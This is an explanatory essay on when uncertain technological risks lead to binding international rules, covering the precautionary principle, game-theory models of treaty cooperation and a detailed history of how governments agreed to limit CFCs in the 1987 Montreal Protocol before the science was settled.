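# When uncertain technological risks lead to binding international rules, and what the number and interests of producers change

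## What is a precautionary international regime?

A precautionary international regime is a set of binding rules that states adopt to guard against a harm that scientists have not yet established. Such regimes are rare. Governments usually wait for proof of harm before they restrict a dangerous product by treaty.

Governments usually agree to binding rules after the evidence of harm is well established, as they did in the Stockholm Convention of 2001. They agreed to eliminate or severely restrict twelve pesticides and industrial chemicals, which IEMA's *WWF lists 20 chemicals to be added to the POPs treaty* (2005), a news item from a British association of environmental managers, ranks among the most hazardous in the world. One was the insecticide DDT, and the United States had already banned most of its uses in 1972. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, however, governments limited chlorofluorocarbons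 (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, before the theory that CFCs destroy the ozone layer had been proven. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, credits a legal petition with forcing an American plan to protect the ozone layer long before the science was certain.

The word "regime" comes from the study of international relations. In *Structural causes and regime consequences*, Krasner (1982) used it for the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that participants in a field have all come to expect of one another. More plainly, a regime is the agreed rules, procedures and bodies by which states govern one matter. It can be binding or voluntary, and it is wider than a treaty. In their survey of the research, Levy, Young and Zürn count informal norms as part of a regime, though nearly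 every environmental regime includes at least one formal agreement. The Stockholm regime, for example, consists of the treaty text, a review committee, a secretariat and a conference of member states that can add chemicals to the treaty.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Scientists can fall short of proof in several ways. Economists since Frank Knight in the 1920s have distinguished risk from uncertainty, and the legal scholar Lianos adds ignorance as a third category in *Synthetic futures and competition law*. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as a motor insurer does from accident records. Under uncertainty, she knows the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Under ignorance, she cannot even list the outcomes.

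This matters in practice because cost-benefit analysis, the regulator's standard tool, runs on probabilities. Analysts score each policy by its expected utility,

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where each u is the worth of one outcome and each p its probability. Under uncertainty the p's are missing, and under ignorance some of the u's are missing too. Most scientific disputes lie somewhere in between. Experts have a rough sense of what is more likely, and no number they would defend, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel.

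What the experts are unsure about also matters. Suppose a factory discharges a new chemical into a lake. Biologists may not know whether the chemical kills fish at all, which is uncertainty about the existence of the harm. They may know that it kills fish above some concentration but not how many would die, which is impact uncertainty. Or they may know roughly how many would die but not whether the lake is at a tenth or nine-tenths of the fatal concentration. This is threshold uncertainty, or uncertainty about where the danger point lies. Each kind can easily occur without the others, and more research on one may not reduce the others.

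### The parts of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. It has no agreed text, but most versions have the same structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall expressed it this way: if evidence stronger than E suggests that an activity poses a threat worse than T, apply a remedy stronger than R. Different choices of E, T and R produce very different principles.

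The threat T may be any harm, only serious and irreversible harm, or only catastrophe. When scientists weigh the evidence E, they ordinarily try mainly to avoid false positives, which are reports of an effect that does not exist. Defenders of precaution accept more false alarms in regulation, where a missed danger can kill people. Toxicologists already work this way when they take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, before accepting it for people, so that 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram. The remedy R can be anything from closer monitoring to a ban, and Randall prefers remedies that produce further evidence as they are applied.

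Regimes also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Regulators have traditionally allowed an activity until its opponents show that it does harm. Under a reversed burden, the people who want to carry out the activity must first show that it is safe, to some set standard. Critics often take this to mean absolute certainty, which hardly anyone proposes. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate its risks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, therefore defends the reversed burden because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for an American think tank that favours light regulation, objects that AI developers would build far less if they had to demonstrate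 harmlessness before release, and that everyone would lose what trial and error teaches.

### What four international texts permit and require

Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is among the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government can still comply without acting if it judges that the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible, or that the measures are too expensive. The declaration is also not a binding treaty.

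Five years earlier, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had announced in its preamble "precautionary measures to control equitably total global emissions" of substances that deplete the ozone layer. They added that measures "should be based on relevant scientific knowledge", so precaution did not mean acting without evidence. A preamble states purposes but creates no duties of its own. The parties' duties came from the numbered articles, which limited production and consumption.

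The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) allows, but does not require, countries to restrict imports of living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seed, when the extent of the possible harm is uncertain. Before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment, the exporting side has a binding duty to notify the importing country. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to reply does not count as consent. Under Article 10(6), a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of the possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate", so the country may refuse the seed on incomplete evidence or let it in.

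The Stockholm Convention has the most demanding of the four wordings, but even it requires only a procedure. When a state proposes a new chemical, a committee screens the proposal and draws up a risk profile. Under Article 8(7)(a), as published on the UN treaty portal InforMEA, the proposal "shall proceed" if the committee decides that the chemical is likely to cause significant harm far from its source, such that global action is warranted. A lack of full certainty cannot stop the proposal. The committee must then evaluate possible controls. Finally, the conference of member states must decide "in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical, under Article 8(9), and it may decide against listing.

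None of the four passages orders a state to restrict anything merely because a harm is possible. Some non-binding texts come closer. The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN resolution, states that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed". The 1998 Wingspread statement, by some 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, called for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

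### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that versions like Wingspread's lead "in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks as well as removing them. A regulator who withholds a medicine until its safety is beyond doubt leaves patients with the disease in the meantime. If every possible harm triggers the principle, it forbids both approving the medicine and withholding it. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes the same case more briefly. It describes a strong version that, unlike the weak one, does not require serious or irreversible damage and reverses the burden of proof.

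A case that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised shows how real the difficulty is. A lake seems to be dying, and experts disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson puts the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
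|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Two cautious people can make opposite choices about adding iron to the lake. One follows maximin, the rule of choosing the least bad worst case, and leaves the lake alone because the worst result is −12 without iron and −17 with it. The other wants to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the gap between the result and the best result then available, and adds the iron because that regret is 5 with iron and 7 without it.

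Sunstein argues that many people find the precautionary principle useful because they see only some of the risks. They weigh losses more heavily than forgone gains, overlook dull hazards in favor of vivid ones, and tend to think of nature as harmless. He also noted that interested parties exploit the principle, citing European farmers who invoke it against American competitors with genetically modified crops.

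Defenders reply that Sunstein attacked a weak version of the principle. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their case, the paralysis follows only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and if the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions have a threshold of seriousness, and in many historical cases one danger was much greater than the other. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner went further and limited the principle to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes; the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes; and the threats are realistic. In such cases, he thinks it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Hansson's lake would not qualify, because even the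 cautious choice might end in a dead lake. Sunstein later accepted a version restricted to catastrophes.

He also complained that weak versions like Rio's are trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. But regulators did disregard warnings about asbestos because a link with lung disease had not been proven. Steel adds that a government which takes the weak version seriously cannot rely on cost-benefit analysis alone where the probabilities are unknown. The objection to strong versions seems sound against the Wingspread statement, but it hardly applies to the treaties, which use weaker versions.

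### A test by dates

The working test for a precautionary regime is whether states adopted binding limits before scientists had established the causal link between the technology and the harm. Precautionary language is not enough, since it can appear in a text that limits nothing. A voluntary code fails the test however early it is adopted, as does a framework convention on its own, because it sets aims and procedures but leaves specific obligations to a later protocol. The Rio Declaration fails because it is not binding, and the Stockholm Convention's original list of chemicals fails because states adopted it after the causal link had been established. The Montreal Protocol passes, but the Cartagena Protocol passes only partly. Exporters accepted a binding procedure while the drafters were still writing of "potential adverse effects", but the protocol sets no fixed limit on the modified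 organisms themselves.

A harm is "established" when specialists broadly agree that the technology causes it. Chemists may accept a reaction in the laboratory years before anyone measures it in the open air, so whether a case looks precautionary can depend on which finding is used to date it. In borderline cases, it is better to give both dates than to force a classification.

### Two games

A weak precautionary principle leaves governments free to act or not, so it cannot explain why they acted on CFCs but not on some other risks. Part of the explanation must be what each state gains or loses from restraint, which can be described with two simple models from game theory.

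Take two states that both produce a suspect chemical. Suppose that restraint costs a state 3 and that each state's restraint brings a benefit of 2 to both of them. If both limit production, each receives 4 and pays 3. In the table, state A's payoff comes first:

| | B limits | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A carries on | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it carries on, and the same holds for B. Both therefore carry on and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had shown restraint. Promises do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. A treaty has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for carrying on would make restraint the better choice for each state, whatever the other did.

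Now suppose that restraint still costs 3, but that one state's restraint is useless by itself, and that each state receives 5 if both hold back:

| | B limits | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| A carries on | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination game, in which A wants to limit production if B does and to continue as before if B continues. A's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that B will limit production. If A puts that probability at p, limiting production is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 to A, which is better than continuing when p is above 0.6. A treaty can succeed without penalties if it makes each side confident enough that the other will limit production. Real negotiators seldom know for certain which game they are in, and experimenters have tested whether doubt about the danger point can turn the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

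### Measuring concentration

When there are more than two producers, the smallest viable coalition also matters. This is the minimum number of producers that must hold back for restraint to benefit those who do. It depends partly on industry concentration, which is how much of a technology's output comes from a few firms, or from firms in a few states.

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms, but it can mislead because it counts large and small firms equally. Economists therefore often add up the market shares of the largest few. They also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms, which gives large firms extra weight and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of output, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If they have 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is 5,200, although the number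 of firms and the combined share of the largest three (90 per cent) are the same. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, about 3.3 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

The same index can be calculated for states, and the result can be very different. If the firms with 40 and 30 per cent are in one country and those with 20 and 10 per cent are in another, the states' shares are 70 and 30 per cent and their index is 5,800, nearly twice the figure for the firms. A single company with ten equal plants in ten countries is a monopoly, but its output is divided equally among those countries, and any of their governments may refuse to sign a treaty. Conversely, if ten equal firms are all in one country, its government could limit the whole industry by domestic law, without a treaty, at least until a rival set up abroad.

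## How did governments agree to limit CFCs before the harm was proven?

On 16 September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The same day, an American research plane flew into the ozone hole over Antarctica to find out whether CFCs were causing it. Before then, governments had discussed the ozone layer for ten years without agreeing on a binding international limit.

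### The hypothesis of 1974

CFCs consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them in 1928 to replace hazardous refrigerants, and by mid-century manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, plastics and hair spray, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, which made them safe to have in a kitchen. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

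In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light splits CFC molecules at that height and sets chlorine atoms free. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. A free oxygen atom then reacts with the chlorine monoxide and releases the chlorine, which can react with ozone again, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

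Few chemists disputed the reactions, but the size of the effect was uncertain because it depended on how dozens of other reactions and the winds of the stratosphere would respond. Rowland and Molina predicted that growing CFC levels could reduce ozone by 7 to 13 per cent over a century. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of 5 to 9 per cent. *The Hole Story*, a sceptical 1992 article in Reason magazine, reports that by 1984 the Academy had concluded that total ozone might rise by 1 per cent. Calculations of this kind included other gases, such as methane, that offset some of the loss from CFCs. Still, the forecasts changed enough that an official who wanted to wait could reasonably ask which one to act on.

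### Ten years without a limit

The first limits were national. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, which American regulators considered a frivolous use that people could easily give up. The bans did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents. These uses grew, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the bans.

International talks started in 1977 at a UN meeting in Washington that produced a research plan. In January 1982 a working group under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began to draft a convention, and the negotiators soon split into two camps. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, the core of what became known as the Toronto Group, wanted every country to ban CFCs in aerosols. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity and a partial cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols.

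Each camp proposed what it had already done at home. An aerosol ban would have required nothing new of the Americans and left their other uses of CFCs free to grow. A cap on capacity would have barely constrained the Europeans, because their factories could produce much more before reaching it. Each side could see the flaw in the other's plan, and better ozone science would not have fixed either flaw.

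Governments could not agree on controls, so they signed a framework convention in Vienna on 22 March 1985. It obliged states to cooperate in research and in developing "agreed measures", but it set no limits, so on its own it fails the test for a precautionary regime. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) quotes a resolution adopted at the same conference, which urged states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" until a protocol took effect. The Toronto Group had also pressed for a commitment to negotiate that protocol. Governments had therefore agreed to try again two months before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was published.

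### From the ozone hole to Montreal

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. By that year the loss had reached about 40 per cent of the historical October average, according to *Science Introduction*, a page from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA. Satellite readings confirmed the loss, which no model had come close to predicting.

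The ozone hole alarmed the public, but negotiators could not easily use it as evidence because nobody knew its cause, and it might have had nothing to do with CFCs. The delegates mostly argued from global forecasts, which did not include the hole. The losses seem to have been, as Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* puts it, "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations".

The forecasts became harder to dismiss in early 1986, when the World Meteorological Organization and NASA published a three-volume assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Until then, governments had been able to choose among rival national reports. The assessment predicted an average global ozone loss of about 9 per cent by the second half of the twenty-first century if emissions of the two main CFCs stayed at their 1980 rate. Emissions were growing again, and continued growth would make the loss greater.

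Before the formal talks resumed that year, UNEP also sponsored two informal workshops, in Rome and Leesburg, Virginia. According to the Stimson Center, this was the first time industry representatives took part as more than observers. At Leesburg, participants discussed controls that could start modestly and tighten as evidence accumulated. That same month, the main American industry lobby accepted limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, soon called for worldwide limits.

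American companies had a reason to want a treaty, because without one they might have faced controls that their European and Japanese competitors escaped. The environmental attorney Alan Miller had drafted the petition that, in Morris's account, forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to plan for action, and by 1987 the agency was under a deadline to decide on new rules.

When talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986, the United States proposed to cut CFCs by 95 per cent. The European Community would at first accept only a freeze, and Britain and France were especially reluctant. Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted deep cuts. By April 1987, opponents of regulation within the Reagan administration had helped reduce the American demand to 50 per cent, while West Germany had come to support large cuts and was pressing its European partners to do the same. UNEP's director, Mostafa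 Tolba, met the most difficult delegations in private and then proposed his own compromises.

A late UNEP draft included the 50 per cent cut but left its timing open, at "[eight] [ten] years" after the treaty took effect. The cut would be automatic unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing half of global consumption, voted to stop it, so governments that doubted the science would have to win a vote to avoid it. The final *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set calendar dates and raised the consumption threshold to two-thirds, which made the cut harder to cancel.

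Fifty-five states and the European Community took part in the final conference, and 24 states and the Community signed on the first day. For five CFCs, the parties agreed to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

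The limits applied to a total in which each gas was weighted by its power to destroy ozone, with CFC-11 at 1.0 and CFC-113 at 0.8. A country that had used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 had a total of 100 + 40 = 140. It had to reach 70 by 1998, but could choose the cheapest way to do so. Some clauses met the needs of particular governments by letting the Community's members share the consumption limits and letting the Soviet Union count factories already under construction.

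The 50 per cent cut fell between the 95 per cent cut the Americans had first asked for and the freeze the Europeans had first offered, and nobody had calculated that it would be safe.

### What scientists knew on the day of signature

| Claim | Evidence on 16 September 1987 |
|---|---|
| Chlorine destroys ozone | Established in the laboratory |
| CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere | Widely accepted |
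| Ozone over Antarctica collapses each spring | Established by ground and satellite measurements |
| CFCs cause the Antarctic collapse | Disputed, with growing evidence in favor |
| CFCs have already thinned ozone worldwide | Claimed from satellite data, under review |

A month before the signature, scientists still disputed the cause of the ozone hole. Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reported for a chemists' magazine on the 160 scientists and technicians who had gathered in Punta Arenas, Chile, to study it. A year earlier there had been three kinds of theory. The first was that solar activity caused the hole, but a 1986 expedition had all but ruled this out by finding very little nitrogen dioxide where the theory required a lot. The second was that chlorine caused it. The third was that nothing was destroying the ozone, and that the winds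 had changed and were bringing in air that contained little of it.

The 1986 expedition had produced good evidence for chlorine. Working from the ground at McMurdo station, researchers estimated that the hole contained 0.5 to 2 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, the product of the first reaction above, compared with about 0.01 in the lower stratosphere over North America. But critics distrusted these figures because the same group had had to revise its figures for another gas, nitrous oxide. Defenders of the wind theory also asked why ozone had fallen at middle latitudes, where the icy clouds that the chlorine theory relied on do not form. Supporters of the rival theories had shouted at each other at a meeting in June. NASA's Robert Watson, a leader of the research, said of the chlorine and wind theories, "We don't know if it's chemistry, we don't know if it's dynamics."

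Six days before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, more of the 1986 results appeared in *Nature*. JPL's press release *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) described reactions on ice crystals that release chlorine in early spring as a "probable cause" of the ozone loss. This strengthened the case against CFCs but did not prove that they were responsible.

The decisive measurements came too late to inform the negotiations. The new expedition's high-altitude plane measured both ozone and chlorine monoxide along its path. On 23 August the two showed little connection. NOAA's *Research Overview* shows that on 16 September, the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, which is what one would expect if chlorine was destroying it. The agency calls that day's data among the most compelling evidence that CFCs were to blame.

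The scientists first announced their findings two weeks after the treaty was signed, so the expedition cannot have persuaded anyone to sign it. NOAA's *Publications* dates the expedition's fact sheet to 30 September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctica’s Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever* reported the provisional finding that chlorine from CFCs and the peculiar Antarctic weather were together thinning the ozone. In their closing statement, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)*, the scientists called their findings preliminary and said they would normally have waited months or years before disclosing them. NASA expected the final results to inform a 1990 review of the treaty, according to The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper.

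### What the later evidence changed

Proof followed quickly. In March 1988 an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere, by about 2 or 3 per cent since 1969. Within weeks, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. In May the Antarctic scientists presented their full results at Snowmass, Colorado. *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, an article in Physics Today that year, said the new data "leave no doubt" that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole. If the cause of the hole was established at Snowmass, governments had acted about eight months before the proof.

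By then it was also clear that a 50 per cent cut would not be enough. One common CFC survives for about a century, so natural processes remove only about 1 per cent of the amount in the air each year. Suppose the air holds 100 units and the world emits 5 more a year, roughly the proportion in the mid-1980s. If emissions were halved to 2.5 units, the total would still rise by 1.5 units in the first year. Emissions would have to fall to 1 unit, a cut of 80 per cent, just to stop the increase.

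In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate the original five CFCs by 2000, with cuts of 50 per cent by 1995 and 85 per cent by 1997. They also added other ozone-depleting chemicals to the controls, including two common industrial solvents. The parties set these stricter and broader limits because of the new evidence, but they had already accepted the principle of a binding limit without it.

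### How the treaty drew states in

CFCs were useful, and a state that stayed out of the agreement could keep using them while still benefiting from the restraint of states that signed. It could even attract factories that had closed elsewhere. The negotiators addressed this problem with trade rules in Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties. They then had to list products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators, and any party that did not object had to ban imports of those from non-parties too. They also had to study whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included electronics. The 1987 text was less strict on exports than many summaries suggest. From 1993, developing countries in the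 treaty could not sell the gases to non-parties. Richer parties could, but those sales would count towards their own consumption. A non-party could avoid the import bans by proving that it fully complied with the limits, so the penalties depended more on whether a country followed the limits than on whether it had joined the treaty.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules changed a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. In an example with ten identical states, as in the earlier two-state dilemma, a state that restrains itself loses 3, and every state, itself included, gains 2. Each state therefore does better by 1 if it stays out of the treaty. If the treaty also restricts trade between members and outsiders, each state might lose 0.25 for every state in the other group.

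| Other states in the treaty | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, with trade limits | Stay out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −3.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | 10.25 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 14 | 12.5 | 12.25 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 15.75 |

With trade limits, a state still prefers to stay out if six or fewer others have joined, but prefers to join once seven have. There are now two stable outcomes, with either nobody or everybody in the treaty, and the problem is to get enough states to join that the rest follow. The trade limits also make it harder to start, because a lone member loses 3.25 instead of 1.

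Governments could ratify the treaty without fear of being left almost alone with the costs, because it would bind nobody until at least eleven states had ratified it and the ratifying parties represented two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The United States used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the treaty had little chance of taking effect without it. The same was true of the European Community. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

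Barrett's argument also depends on whether members would carry out their threat to restrict trade, which would hurt them too. They had a good reason to do so, because an import ban protected their own manufacturers from competitors who had accepted no limits. It is harder to say how many states joined because of the trade restrictions, since the scientific evidence, the price of substitutes and the offer of money were all changing in the same few years.

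### Tightening and paying

Treaties usually change slowly because each state must ratify each amendment. The negotiators avoided this delay for chemicals the treaty already controlled. Under Article 2(9), the parties first try to agree on deeper cuts by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this majority represents at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

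New chemicals and new institutions still required ratification. According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the amendment that the parties agreed in London in June 1990 took effect only in August 1992, and only for states that had ratified it. But cuts that they agreed as adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound every party from September 1993 without ratification. Governments could accept a modest first step on uncertain evidence because they did not need a new treaty to correct it.

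Developing countries used few CFCs, but they expected to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. For China and India, with about 1.85 billion people between them, that limit allowed about 555,000 tonnes a year, around half of what the world used in 1986. Neither country signed in 1987, and India attended the conference only as an observer.

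In the original text, the parties promised only to "facilitate" subsidies and access to substitutes. In London, the richer parties agreed to pay developing countries' extra compliance costs and set up the Multilateral Fund to do so. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others, and a decision needs a majority within each group. The Stimson Center calls the funding a critical factor in getting more states to sign, including China, and puts contributions at $5 billion by November 2023. The fund made joining affordable for poor countries, which could lose money under the trade limits if they stayed out.

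### Four explanations of the agreement

A good explanation has to show why governments failed to agree to limit CFCs in March 1985, why they succeeded in September 1987, and why governments with the same scientific evidence took opposite positions in between.

The political scientist Peter Haas gave most of the credit to an "epistemic community" of experts. He used the term for a network of specialists who share both a view of what causes a problem and a wish to see it solved. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, brought it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced the timing of the policies. They certainly did much of this. But the chart *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, as a member of the network. We would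 expect policy to follow the community's views if the community includes the people who make policy. The chart also lists Joseph Farman, the British discoverer of the ozone hole, yet Britain's government was among the most reluctant.

Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, looked instead at how people presented the evidence. She argued that facts do not lead to a policy by themselves, and she stressed the role of "knowledge brokers", many of them at the EPA, who translated the science for politicians. They could talk about how much chlorine would build up in the atmosphere instead of how much ozone would disappear. There was little dispute about emissions and how long the gases last, the main factors in chlorine buildup, while forecasts of ozone loss kept changing. Litfin's account also explains how the ozone hole could affect the talks, even though delegates had officially set it aside, by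 making a distant danger easy to imagine. Its weakness is that European officials heard the same presentation and for a long time were not persuaded.

Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), thought that the form of the scientific advice mattered more. In his view, the 1986 WMO-NASA assessment succeeded because it was international and authoritative, and because it showed that continued growth in CFCs would do serious damage under any of the leading models. After that, governments could no longer cite whichever national report suited them. Of the four explanations, this one fits the dates best, since the talks were deadlocked before the assessment and moved soon after it. It explains much less about the size of the cut, because the Americans and the Europeans had the same assessment when the Americans asked for a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans for a freeze.

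Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) turned to national interests. They sorted countries by how vulnerable they were to the damage, which for ozone they measured by skin cancer, and by how much it would cost them to prevent it. Countries with high vulnerability and low costs should push for a treaty, and those with low vulnerability and high costs should drag their feet. Sunstein later made a similar argument about the United States from the EPA's own cost-benefit analysis. In billions of 1985 dollars, the figures for the United States were:

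| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States follows the Protocol alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties follow the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it was not in a prisoners' dilemma. It wanted a treaty because its gain would then be more than twice as large. The numbers rest on models of ozone loss that were still in dispute, and on skin-cancer deaths over more than a century. They also cannot explain why the European Community gave way in 1987, since Europeans were no more vulnerable to skin cancer than they had been in 1985. The prospect of substitutes had lowered the expected cost of a cut, but accounting for that means considering the companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, complains that state-centered explanations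 tend to neglect them.

Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejected both corporate profit-seeking and expert consensus as sufficient causes and preferred to trace the events. That seems wise, although some causes can still be matched to particular events. National interests explain fairly well which countries pushed for limits and which resisted, and the assessment best explains why the deadlock ended when it did. Neither would have brought in almost every country without the trade rules and the fund.

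### Was it really precautionary?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol after scientists had established the mechanism of harm but before they had established the damage. Chemists had accepted since the 1970s that chlorine destroys ozone. Scientists did not establish that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole, or that the ozone layer was thinning elsewhere, until the winter and spring after the signing. The agreement can fairly be called precautionary, although governments were acting on more than a bare suspicion.

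Governments may not have needed a precautionary principle to limit CFCs before the harm was proven. The EPA estimated that acting alone would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $1,373 billion. Even assuming no benefits if the theory of ozone depletion was wrong, acting was worthwhile if the theory had more than a 1.5 per cent chance of being right (21 ÷ 1,373 = 0.015). In 1987 even most sceptics would have put the chance higher than that. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore justified action without proof, at least for a country that trusted the estimates.

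Governments that expected higher costs or smaller benefits had less reason to agree, but the treaty required relatively little of them at first. They accepted a freeze and a cut of one half, and the full cut would not begin for almost eleven years. They did not agree to eliminate CFCs until 1990, two years after the Snowmass meeting.

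## Does scientific uncertainty prevent agreement?

Scientific uncertainty does not always prevent agreement. Governments agreed to limit CFCs while scientists were still arguing about what the gases did to the ozone layer. Theorists disagree about whether uncertainty usually makes agreement harder or easier. In laboratory experiments, groups cooperated well when they did not know how large a loss would be, but badly when they did not know how much restraint would prevent it.

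### The veil of uncertainty

People who cannot tell how a rule will affect them have a reason to choose a fair one. In 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that someone who does not know whether she will end up in the majority or the minority will look for constitutional rules she could accept in either position. They called this lack of knowledge the veil of uncertainty. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, contrasts it with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their own place in society. Under Brennan and Buchanan's veil, people know who they are but find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. Young thought this uncertainty could help states agree on the core of an environmental treaty.

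Young put the argument in words only. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, built a mathematical version with two countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's payoff is

πᵢ = θᵢQ − cᵢqᵢ²/2,

where qᵢ is the country's own cut in pollution, Q is the total cut by both, cᵢ sets how expensive its cuts are, and θᵢ is its benefit from each unit of Q. Each θ may be anything between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.

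Let c be 1 for both countries, and suppose that before either knows its θ, each expects it to be 0.5. Without a treaty, each would cut 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.375. If they chose the cuts that maximize their combined expected payoff, each would cut 1 and expect a payoff of 0.5. Both therefore expect to gain from a treaty requiring the larger cuts, so both should sign it.

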